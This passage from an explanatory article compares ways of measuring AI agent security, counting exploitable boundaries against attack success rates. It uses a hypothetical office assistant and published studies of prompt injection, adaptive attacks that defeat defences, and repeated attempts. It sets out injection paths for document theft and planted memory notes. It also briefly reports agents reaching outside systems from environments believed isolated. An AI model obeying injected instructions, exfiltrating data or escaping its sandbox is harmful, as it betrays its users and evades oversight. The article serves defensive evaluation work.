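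Hiding every tool would also bring all three measures to zero. Iyer and Suresh Babu therefore also measure how often the tool needed next is visible and how many tasks fail because the agent never saw a tool it could have been authorised to use. A count of exploitable boundaries needs a similar check that the assistant can still do its work, since a company can always close B2 by not letting the assistant read mail.

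*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counted the capabilities of 6,309 agent skills from two marketplaces and distinguished attack surface from risk and threat. A skill's attack surface is the set of capabilities for which its files contain evidence. Risk is the severity of the resulting exposure, and threat is evidence of malicious intent.

There was evidence that half the skills could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could write files, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. Seven in ten had at least one of these capabilities. About a quarter had serious exposure, but only one in 20 was judged suspicious or malicious. Filtering out malicious skills would therefore leave most of this attack surface in place.

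The skills' own declarations are a poor basis for the count. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools, and 59% of those declared less than their files could do. Pandey and colleagues used language models to read the files, but human reviewers had not finished checking samples of the results, so no precision has been published for the capability figures. Even a perfect count would address only the authority part of the test for an exploitable boundary.

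### Boundary failures in OpenClaw

Repeated attacks can show how often a boundary fails, not just whether it fails. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) measured this in OpenClaw configurations with one to seven agents. Its model has one trust boundary between outside data and the agents' reasoning, and another between that reasoning and command execution. A boundary fails when its check accepts an input and the system then gains authority that no policy allows.

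failure probability = violating crossings ÷ tested crossings

To combine the boundaries, they weight each failure probability by the impact of a failure there and add up the results:

boundary instability = Σ (failure probability of a boundary × its impact)

The agents ran on GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4-Maverick. The attacks were fixed in advance and covered confused roles, pressure to use a tool, requests styled as policy and hidden instructions. The main comparison of different numbers of agents used 800 trials per configuration. The researchers kept the attacker, environment and random seed the same with and without the added controls, and the before-and-after count needs the same consistency.

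| Measure | No attack | Attack | Attack with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary instability | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Privilege drift (unintended gain in authority) | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The controls reduced boundary instability by 37%. But the system already scored 0.18 without an attack, and the excess over that level fell from 0.28 to 0.11, a 61% reduction. Both percentages are correct, so reports of a percentage reduction should include the baseline used.

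The weights are harder to assess. The paper says a boundary's impact can reflect the authority an attacker might gain, access to valuable credentials and how critical the permitted actions are, but gives no values. It also weights the attacker's abilities to get a single strength score, and says only that the researchers fixed those weights beforehand to match realistic priorities in companies. Fixing the weights in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to improve the result, but without the values a reader can't recalculate the score or try other weights.

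The choice of weights can reverse a conclusion about whether a change improves security. Suppose that a change to the office assistant lowers the failure probability at B8 from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises it at B7 from 0.1 to 0.2. With equal weights of 1, the sum falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If B7 has a weight of 3 because nobody monitors web requests, the sum rises from 0.7 to 0.8. Jamshidi and colleagues sensibly avoid weights by accepting a control only if the failure probability falls at every boundary.

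In the study's best-known result, attackers succeeded in 24% of trials with one agent and 86% with seven when the system carried out any action that at least one agent proposed. If each agent resists with probability 0.76 and the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of n agents fails is 1 − 0.76ⁿ. For seven agents that is about 0.85, close to the measured 86%. The researchers also tested a rule that required at least half the agents to propose the same action.

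| Agents | Any agent can trigger: measured | Any agent: if independent | Half must agree: measured | Half must agree: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.06 |

The two rules lead to conflicting conclusions. Under the first, the agents seem to fail independently, which is surprising because they share three models and face the same attacks. Under the second, attackers succeed against seven agents eight times as often as they would if the agents failed independently, so many agents must be failing together.

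Shared failures can't explain both results either. If 48% of trials had at least four compromised agents and another 38% had at least one, the average would be at least 0.48 × 4 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.3 compromised agents per trial, which is a third of the seven rather than 24%. Perhaps agents were easier to compromise in groups, or the experiments differed in some other way. In separate tests of the three models, attacks succeeded 31% to 37% of the time, which would fit the group results better than 24% does. Letting any agent trigger an action plausibly multiplies the risk, and requiring agreement plausibly helps, but there is little reason to trust the exact figures.

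The added controls included approval for high-impact tools, filters on incoming text, rules for installing skills, process isolation and limits on network access. Together they cut the rates of successful attacks and boundary failures by 0.10 each. The paper also reports that privilege drift fell by 0.02, although its own averages, 0.21 and 0.09, differ by 0.12. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 93% to 89%, and the median delay rose from 420 to 468 milliseconds.

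The average combines very different results for different attacks. The researchers' risk score fell by 0.15 for attacks that confuse the agent's role, but rose by 0.01 for hidden instructions, the kind that an outsider would plant in an office email. With the controls on, attacks still succeeded in 19% to 28% of trials, depending on the model. A successful attack has to cross both boundaries that the paper models, so both remain exploitable, and the before-and-after count would show no reduction.

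### What evaluations usually report

Published evaluations rarely report a percentage reduction in exploitable boundaries. More often, researchers run the same attacks on two versions of an agent and compare the success rates. Chen and colleagues found a similar emphasis on attack success in the ten benchmarks they examined. They consider these benchmarks good for measuring this but poor for judging how securely a platform is built.

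*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) compares two versions of an application that writes medical reports about synthetic patients. In the first version, a single agent had all the tools, and the application built its prompts from copies of records held on the user's side, so a logged-in user could change a prompt on its way to the server. The redesigned version built prompts on the server, divided the work among several agents with limited data and tools, blocked tool calls that weren't on an approved list, and screened report requests for injected text.

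Kearns wrote 20 attacks for each of three routes and ran each attack once on five models. An attack counted as successful if it moved the output in the direction the attacker intended.

| Route of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Instructions in free-text fields of the patient's record | 42% | 25% |
| Changes to the request on its way to the server | 59% | Not tested, route removed |

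If each route counts as one boundary, the redesign reduced the number of exploitable boundaries from three to two, or by 33%. The study itself doesn't count boundaries. The success rates suggest a larger improvement. The average over the two routes tested in both versions fell from 36.5% to 17.5%, a reduction of 52%. If the removed route counts as 0%, the average over all three falls from 44% to about 12%, a reduction of 73%. However, Kearns reports that route as absent by design, not as a measured 0%, and notes that it is absent only for an attacker limited to changing requests.

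The redesign's effect depended even more on the type of harm than on the route. Before the redesign, 17 of 50 attempts to make the agents misuse a tool or replace the report with the attacker's text succeeded, and afterward none did. Attacks through free-text fields that tried to change the diagnosis succeeded almost as often as before, in 22 of 30 attempts compared with 23. These attacks needed no forbidden tool or record, because stating a diagnosis is the agent's job. Two attacks worded as physicians' notes succeeded on every model in both versions. For a hospital, a false diagnosis in an otherwise normal report may be the worst of these outcomes.

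The evidence also doesn't show which control was responsible for the improvement. Forty-three attacks that had succeeded on the first version failed on the second. The screening accounts for at most six of these and the list of permitted tools for another six, but the logs don't explain the other 31. Five attacks succeeded only on the redesign, perhaps by chance, since each ran once. Kearns scored all the outcomes alone, knowing which version had produced them, and didn't adapt the attacks to the finished defences. An attacker who adapted them would probably achieve success rates higher than 10% and 25%.

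These studies differ in what they count and in how they reach a verdict:

| Evaluation | What it counts | Who or what judges | Attacks run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Successful attacks by route | One person who knew the version | Yes, 500 trials |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Failed crossings, successful attacks and gains in authority | Measurements of the system's state | Yes, attacks fixed in advance |
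| Iyer and Suresh Babu | Visible tools by risk and authorisation | Software, using labels from two annotators | Yes, injected instructions |
| Pandey and colleagues | Capabilities of skills | Language models, with human checks of samples | No, they ran the skills in a sandbox |

Like tool counts, attack success rates should be reported alongside a measure of task completion, because an agent that does nothing is hard to attack. Zhang and Lu report how many tasks agents complete while under attack. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the agent's model, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks, but the task completion rate was 33.79 percentage points lower than for an undefended agent. ATrust let 0.37% of attacks succeed and raised the completion rate by 4.63 points. A ranking by attack success alone would put CaMeL first, but a company that needs the work done would probably choose ATrust.

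## Why the count is only a partial guide to security

Redesign Y restricts only where the office assistant may send web requests and mail, leaving its inputs and memory unchanged. The mail connector accepts only addresses inside the company. The browser opens only a few price-comparison sites, where outsiders can post reviews but the assistant can't because it has no account. The attacker controls none of these sites or addresses, and the sites don't publish or pass on what the assistant sends them.

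Redesign Y's two lists prevent document theft through B7 and B8, which reduces the number of exploitable boundaries from six to four, or by 33%. Redesign X, which kept web pages out of the context and removed the memory, reduced it by 50%. But Y blocks all eight listed theft paths, because each ends in B7 or B8, while X leaves two open. With the same invented probabilities as before, the chance of theft is 0.297 under X and, if both lists work, zero under Y.

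The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, gives a list of approved recipients as one way to protect an inbox, but warns that such restrictions may make an agent less useful. Under Y, for instance, the assistant can no longer answer a supplier.

Y still allows several harms. A hostile mail can make the assistant misquote a price in its summary, and the employee may act on the false price. The assistant can also mail that price to the purchasing team in the employee's name, because the team is on the list, or store it in a note for later sessions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that controls on an agent's actions do not stop attacks whose only effect is misleading text. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms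 from what it is meant to prevent.

So B8 is closed against only one kind of breach. If the security policy also forbids outsiders from causing false mail to be sent in an employee's name, B8 is still exploitable under Y and the count falls only to five.

### One open path can be enough

An attacker needs only one working path, so closing half the boundaries may achieve little. In the OpenClaw study, for example, attacks still succeeded in up to 28% of trials with the added controls. A high count can also mislead, because the number of weak nodes AgentLens marked in an agent poorly predicted the number of vulnerabilities.

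This is a good reason not to read the percentage as a reduction in risk, but a weaker reason not to count, because an analyst who has traced the paths can easily check whether the closed boundaries form a cut set. For the theft of a document, the boundaries that Y closes (B7 and B8) form a cut set, but the ones that X closes (B3, B5 and B6) do not.

### Boundaries differ in what an attacker gains

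The count gives every boundary the same weight, although a false note and a stolen contract do very different amounts of damage. Attack success rates have the same weakness when testers average them over different harms. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five tasks that an attacker might set a hijacked agent, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual tasks varied widely. Running a malicious script often worked and could enable many further attacks. Mass theft of data worked less often, but CAISI warns against ignoring it for that reason. The tests used a model from October 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the problem with averaging remains.

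One possible reply is to weight each boundary by its consequences. However, the OpenClaw study showed how hard it is to assess a weighted score when nobody publishes the weights. It is simpler to list the harms separately:

| | Original | Redesign X | Redesign Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable boundaries | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| An outsider obtains an internal document | Possible | Possible | No listed path |
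| Colleagues receive a false price in the employee's name | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The employee reads a misleading summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| A planted note affects later sessions | Possible | Not possible | Possible |

A company that mainly fears theft would choose Y. A company that makes large purchases based on the assistant's summaries benefits little from either redesign and should look for a way to check prices.

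### The percentage depends on how the analyst divides the system

Published lists of an agent's boundaries differ in length and content, and the choice of list can reverse the ranking of X and Y. An analyst could split B7 into addresses and form entries, and B8 into text and attachments. The analyst could instead merge all eight boundaries into three groups, incoming text, memory and outgoing actions, and call a group exploitable if any part of it is.

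| Division | Original | Redesign X | Redesign Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight listed boundaries | 6 | 3 (50% fewer) | 4 (33% fewer) |
| B7 and B8 each split in two | 8 | 5 (38% fewer) | 4 (50% fewer) |
| Three broad groups | 3 | 2 (33% fewer) | 2 (33% fewer) |

An analyst who wanted X or Y to look better could pick a division to suit.

Evaluators can solve this by settling the division before they judge either version, and by publishing it. Even then, the percentage is meaningful only for that list, so a company's 50% reduction does not necessarily mean it improved its agent more than a company reporting 33%.

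### The list may be incomplete

Suppose the company's mail server has a rule that saves incoming email attachments with the internal documents. The analyst didn't know about the rule because it isn't part of the assistant. The analyst counted B4 as not exploitable because only staff could write documents, but the rule lets an outsider add one by email.

B4 is now an entry point. The assistant may find the hostile attachment during an ordinary document search, even if nobody asks it to open any mail. This turns X's two direct paths into four:

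1. Hostile mail (B2), price list (B4), web request (B7)
2. Hostile mail (B2), price list (B4), outgoing mail (B8)
3. Filed attachment (B4), price list (B4), web request (B7)
4. Filed attachment (B4), price list (B4), outgoing mail (B8)

If the attachment also works with probability 0.3, independently of the mail, the chance of theft under X is 0.505 instead of 0.297. This matches the earlier figure for the original assistant, because the attacker has lost one entry and gained another. B4 also becomes exploitable, as does a ninth boundary, the flow from the mail server into the document store. The correct counts are therefore eight before X and five after it, a reduction of 38%.

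A more advanced defence could make the same mistake. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of Fides, which restricts data flows according to labels, treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. A filed attachment without a label would then be trusted as much as a colleague's report.

Sometimes an analyst lists a boundary but wrongly believes it is closed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems from environments believed to be isolated. An analyst would probably have marked the boundary between those environments and the outside world "not exploitable".

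No analyst can prove that a list is complete. Attack tests have the same problem, because a tester who doesn't know about the mail rule won't mail a hostile attachment and wait for a document search. Liu measured how much a fixed set of attacks can miss by removing 16 checks from a controller, one at a time, and rerunning the same 18 attacks. For seven of the checks, no additional attack succeeded after the check was removed. But for six of those seven, a test designed for that check did give a different result. Without one of these checks, for example, a caller could read a note without permission by naming a different resource from the one the software opened.

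It also helps to put controls where they still work if the analyst has missed something. Y still prevents the theft in the mail rule example, because the document has to leave over B7 or B8 no matter how the hostile text arrived. But Y would fail if the analyst had missed an exit, such as a chat window that loads images automatically.

### Repeated attempts

The chance of 0.297 under X is for a single attempt, and an outsider can easily send another mail. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

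1 − (1 − 0.297)ⁿ

This is about 0.65 for three attempts and 0.97 for ten. The count of exploitable boundaries remains three throughout.

Real attempts are not fully independent. Several tests of Anthropic's Claude models show how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for two later models. The last column shows the success rate we would expect from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

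| Model and source | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, without safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

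The measured rates are always lower than the rates calculated by treating attempts as independent, probably because some situations resist nearly every attack while in others an attack soon succeeds. In the extreme case, an attack that always works in one fifth of situations and never works in the rest has a success rate of 20%, whether it is tried once or a thousand times. The calculation is therefore useful as a warning but doesn't reliably predict the success rate, so testers have to measure repeated attempts directly.

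The setting also matters. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Even so, this is a large improvement, which a count of boundaries would not show. If the company gave the office assistant a better model and a hostile mail's chance of working fell from 0.3 to 0.002, X's chance of theft per attempt would fall from 0.297 to about 0.002. B2 would still count as exploitable, because nothing reliably stops the attack.

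### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who fails can change the attack to suit the defence. A fixed set of test attacks doesn't include this adaptation, so the results can make an agent look much more secure than it is.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The defences worked by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering text, or hiding a secret signal that an attack would disturb. The researchers, mostly using software, proposed attacks, scored the results, kept the promising ones and tried again. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

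In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the defences had success rates near zero. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96% under adapted attacks. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

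These results are for a strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a lot of computing power, and against some filters the attack software could see the filter's confidence score, which an outsider emailing the office assistant could not. The defences also faced different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them. But the study is strong evidence that a low rate against old attacks is a poor guide to the rate against new ones.

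Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in use and sees only whether an attack succeeded. For each goal, a language model had six rounds to improve the attack. Adaptation still made a clear difference against agents running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Learned filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
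| DataFilter | Learned filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Learned filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions, partly enforced by a model | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Defences that restrict the agent's actions generally resisted attacks better than filters did. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced success on legitimate tasks the most. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of rules, reduced task success by at most seven percentage points. Adapted attacks succeeded against it 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

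Narisetty and colleagues also tested Progent, using a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their adapted attack had an even lower success rate, 2.6%, but they acknowledge that it may have been a poor attack. Their study is small, comes from a company that builds agent security tools, and has not been peer reviewed. Together with Ma and colleagues' results, it still suggests that fixed limits on actions are harder to get around than filters, although no one has yet tested such limits as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues tested the earlier defences.

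The count is the safer guide here, because B2 would still count as exploitable with PIGuard installed. A company that relied on the measured 0.0% would have been surprised by the 28.0%.

How employees word their requests also affects the risk. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time with GPT-4o-mini when the user let outside text decide what the agent should do, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of more specific request. In the office, "deal with today's mail" is therefore probably riskier than "summarise this quote", although the assistant's boundaries are the same for both.

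### Measuring outcomes

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, used the attack success rate to study how agents handle powerful permissions. They built a sandbox, GrantBox, with ten MCP servers and 122 tools for work such as managing cloud services, databases, files and mail. Software generated 100 legitimate requests, expected to need an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones disguised with plausible reasons. The researchers ran each legitimate request five times, inserting one randomly chosen malicious request per run.

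The tests covered GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, with 500 attack cases per model in each of two settings. On average, attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step after seeing the previous result, and 79.05% when it wrote a full plan first. Planning helped most with Gemini 3 Flash, where the attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 74.6%, but with DeepSeek-V3 the rate rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%.

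The two modes had the same tools and received the same kinds of hostile text, so a boundary list would probably look much the same for both and wouldn't show the difference in their attack success rates. But those rates apply to these models without added defences, and to attacks designed to be persuasive. They can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5, which comes from another benchmark.

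Stealing data was only one of the study's five types of harm. The others were disrupting infrastructure, destroying data, tampering with a workspace and exhausting resources, none of which requires data to leave the company. For an agent with tools like those in the study, lists of permitted recipients and websites would not prevent most of these types of harm.

**Task success under the defence** shows how much the defence interferes with the agent's work. Ma and colleagues measure it without an attack, to see what the defence itself prevents, and with one, to see whether the agent still does its job. On Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced task success without an attack from 70.2% to 45.6%. The undefended model already resisted 99.7% of the fixed attacks, so a company that faced only those attacks would have lost a lot of task success for very little extra security. Narisetty and colleagues found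 that Progent reduced task success under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

**Time to contain** measures how long an attack continues before someone stops it. Suppose the office assistant starts leaking documents at 9:00, an engineer notices at 10:00, and the company withdraws the assistant's mail token at 10:10. If the documents were leaking only through mail, the time to contain is 70 minutes. If the attacker had also planted a note, the company would have to delete it too to contain the attack, because withdrawing the token wouldn't remove it.

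A fast response depends on good records, but neither the boundary count nor the success rate measures their quality. When Liu removed the logging from the controller, none of the 18 attacks became more successful, but the evidence needed to investigate them was gone.

### The case for counting

Outcome tests take a lot of work. GrantBox needed 4,000 attack runs, as well as software to restore the environment after harmful ones. A good test against an adaptive attacker needs people or software to keep designing new attacks. An analyst can count boundaries from the design and configuration without a collection of attacks, even before anybody has built the agent. Counting is also useful where no suitable test exists. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems still lack standard benchmarks or testing methods.

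A boundary list also shows an engineer where the problem is and what to repair, which a success rate of 28% does not. The entry for B8 records that the assistant can send mail to anyone and that no control restricts it. The engineer can add a list of allowed recipients and check that the code enforces it.

Counts also work well for comparing two versions of the same agent. Attack results vary from run to run and go out of date as models and attacks change. But if the list of boundaries, the attacker model and the standard of evidence stay fixed, a verdict changes only when the design changes or someone finds a mistake. The count is therefore a useful routine check after each change, though a poor estimate of risk. If a new release adds an exploitable boundary, the team should find out why before deploying it.

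### What to report beside the count

A reader needs enough information to repeat the count and to see what it leaves out. For redesign Y, the report could look like this:

| What to state | Entry for redesign Y |
|---|---|
| Boundary list and how the analyst divided it | B1 to B8, with separate rows where different people or safeguards control the flow; replies to the user and traffic to the model's host left out |
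| Attacker | An outsider who can send mail and post reviews on permitted sites |
| Breach | Theft of an internal document |
| Counts | Six before, four after (33% fewer) |
| Evidence for the verdicts | Design only |
| Remaining paths | None listed for theft; false mail to colleagues, misleading summaries and planted notes still possible |
| Attack tests | None |
| Effect on legitimate work | No mail to suppliers and no unlisted websites; number of failed tasks not measured |
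| Time to contain | Not measured |

The empty results belong in the report because "33% fewer exploitable boundaries" could otherwise suggest that someone had attacked the new version and failed.

If there are attack tests, the report should list the model, harness and setting, and whether safeguards were on. For Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that single attempts succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The report should also include the number of attempts, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether a percentage refers to attempts or scenarios. If an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 20 scenarios and succeeds once in each of five scenarios, the success rate is 2.5% per attempt but 25% per scenario.

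Runs that end in a timeout or an error need their own category. Liu doesn't count them as prevented attacks, because the attack might have worked if the run had continued. In one of the scripted tests, the operator refused a legitimate step that the attack depended on, so the attack never took place and Liu recorded the result as inconclusive.
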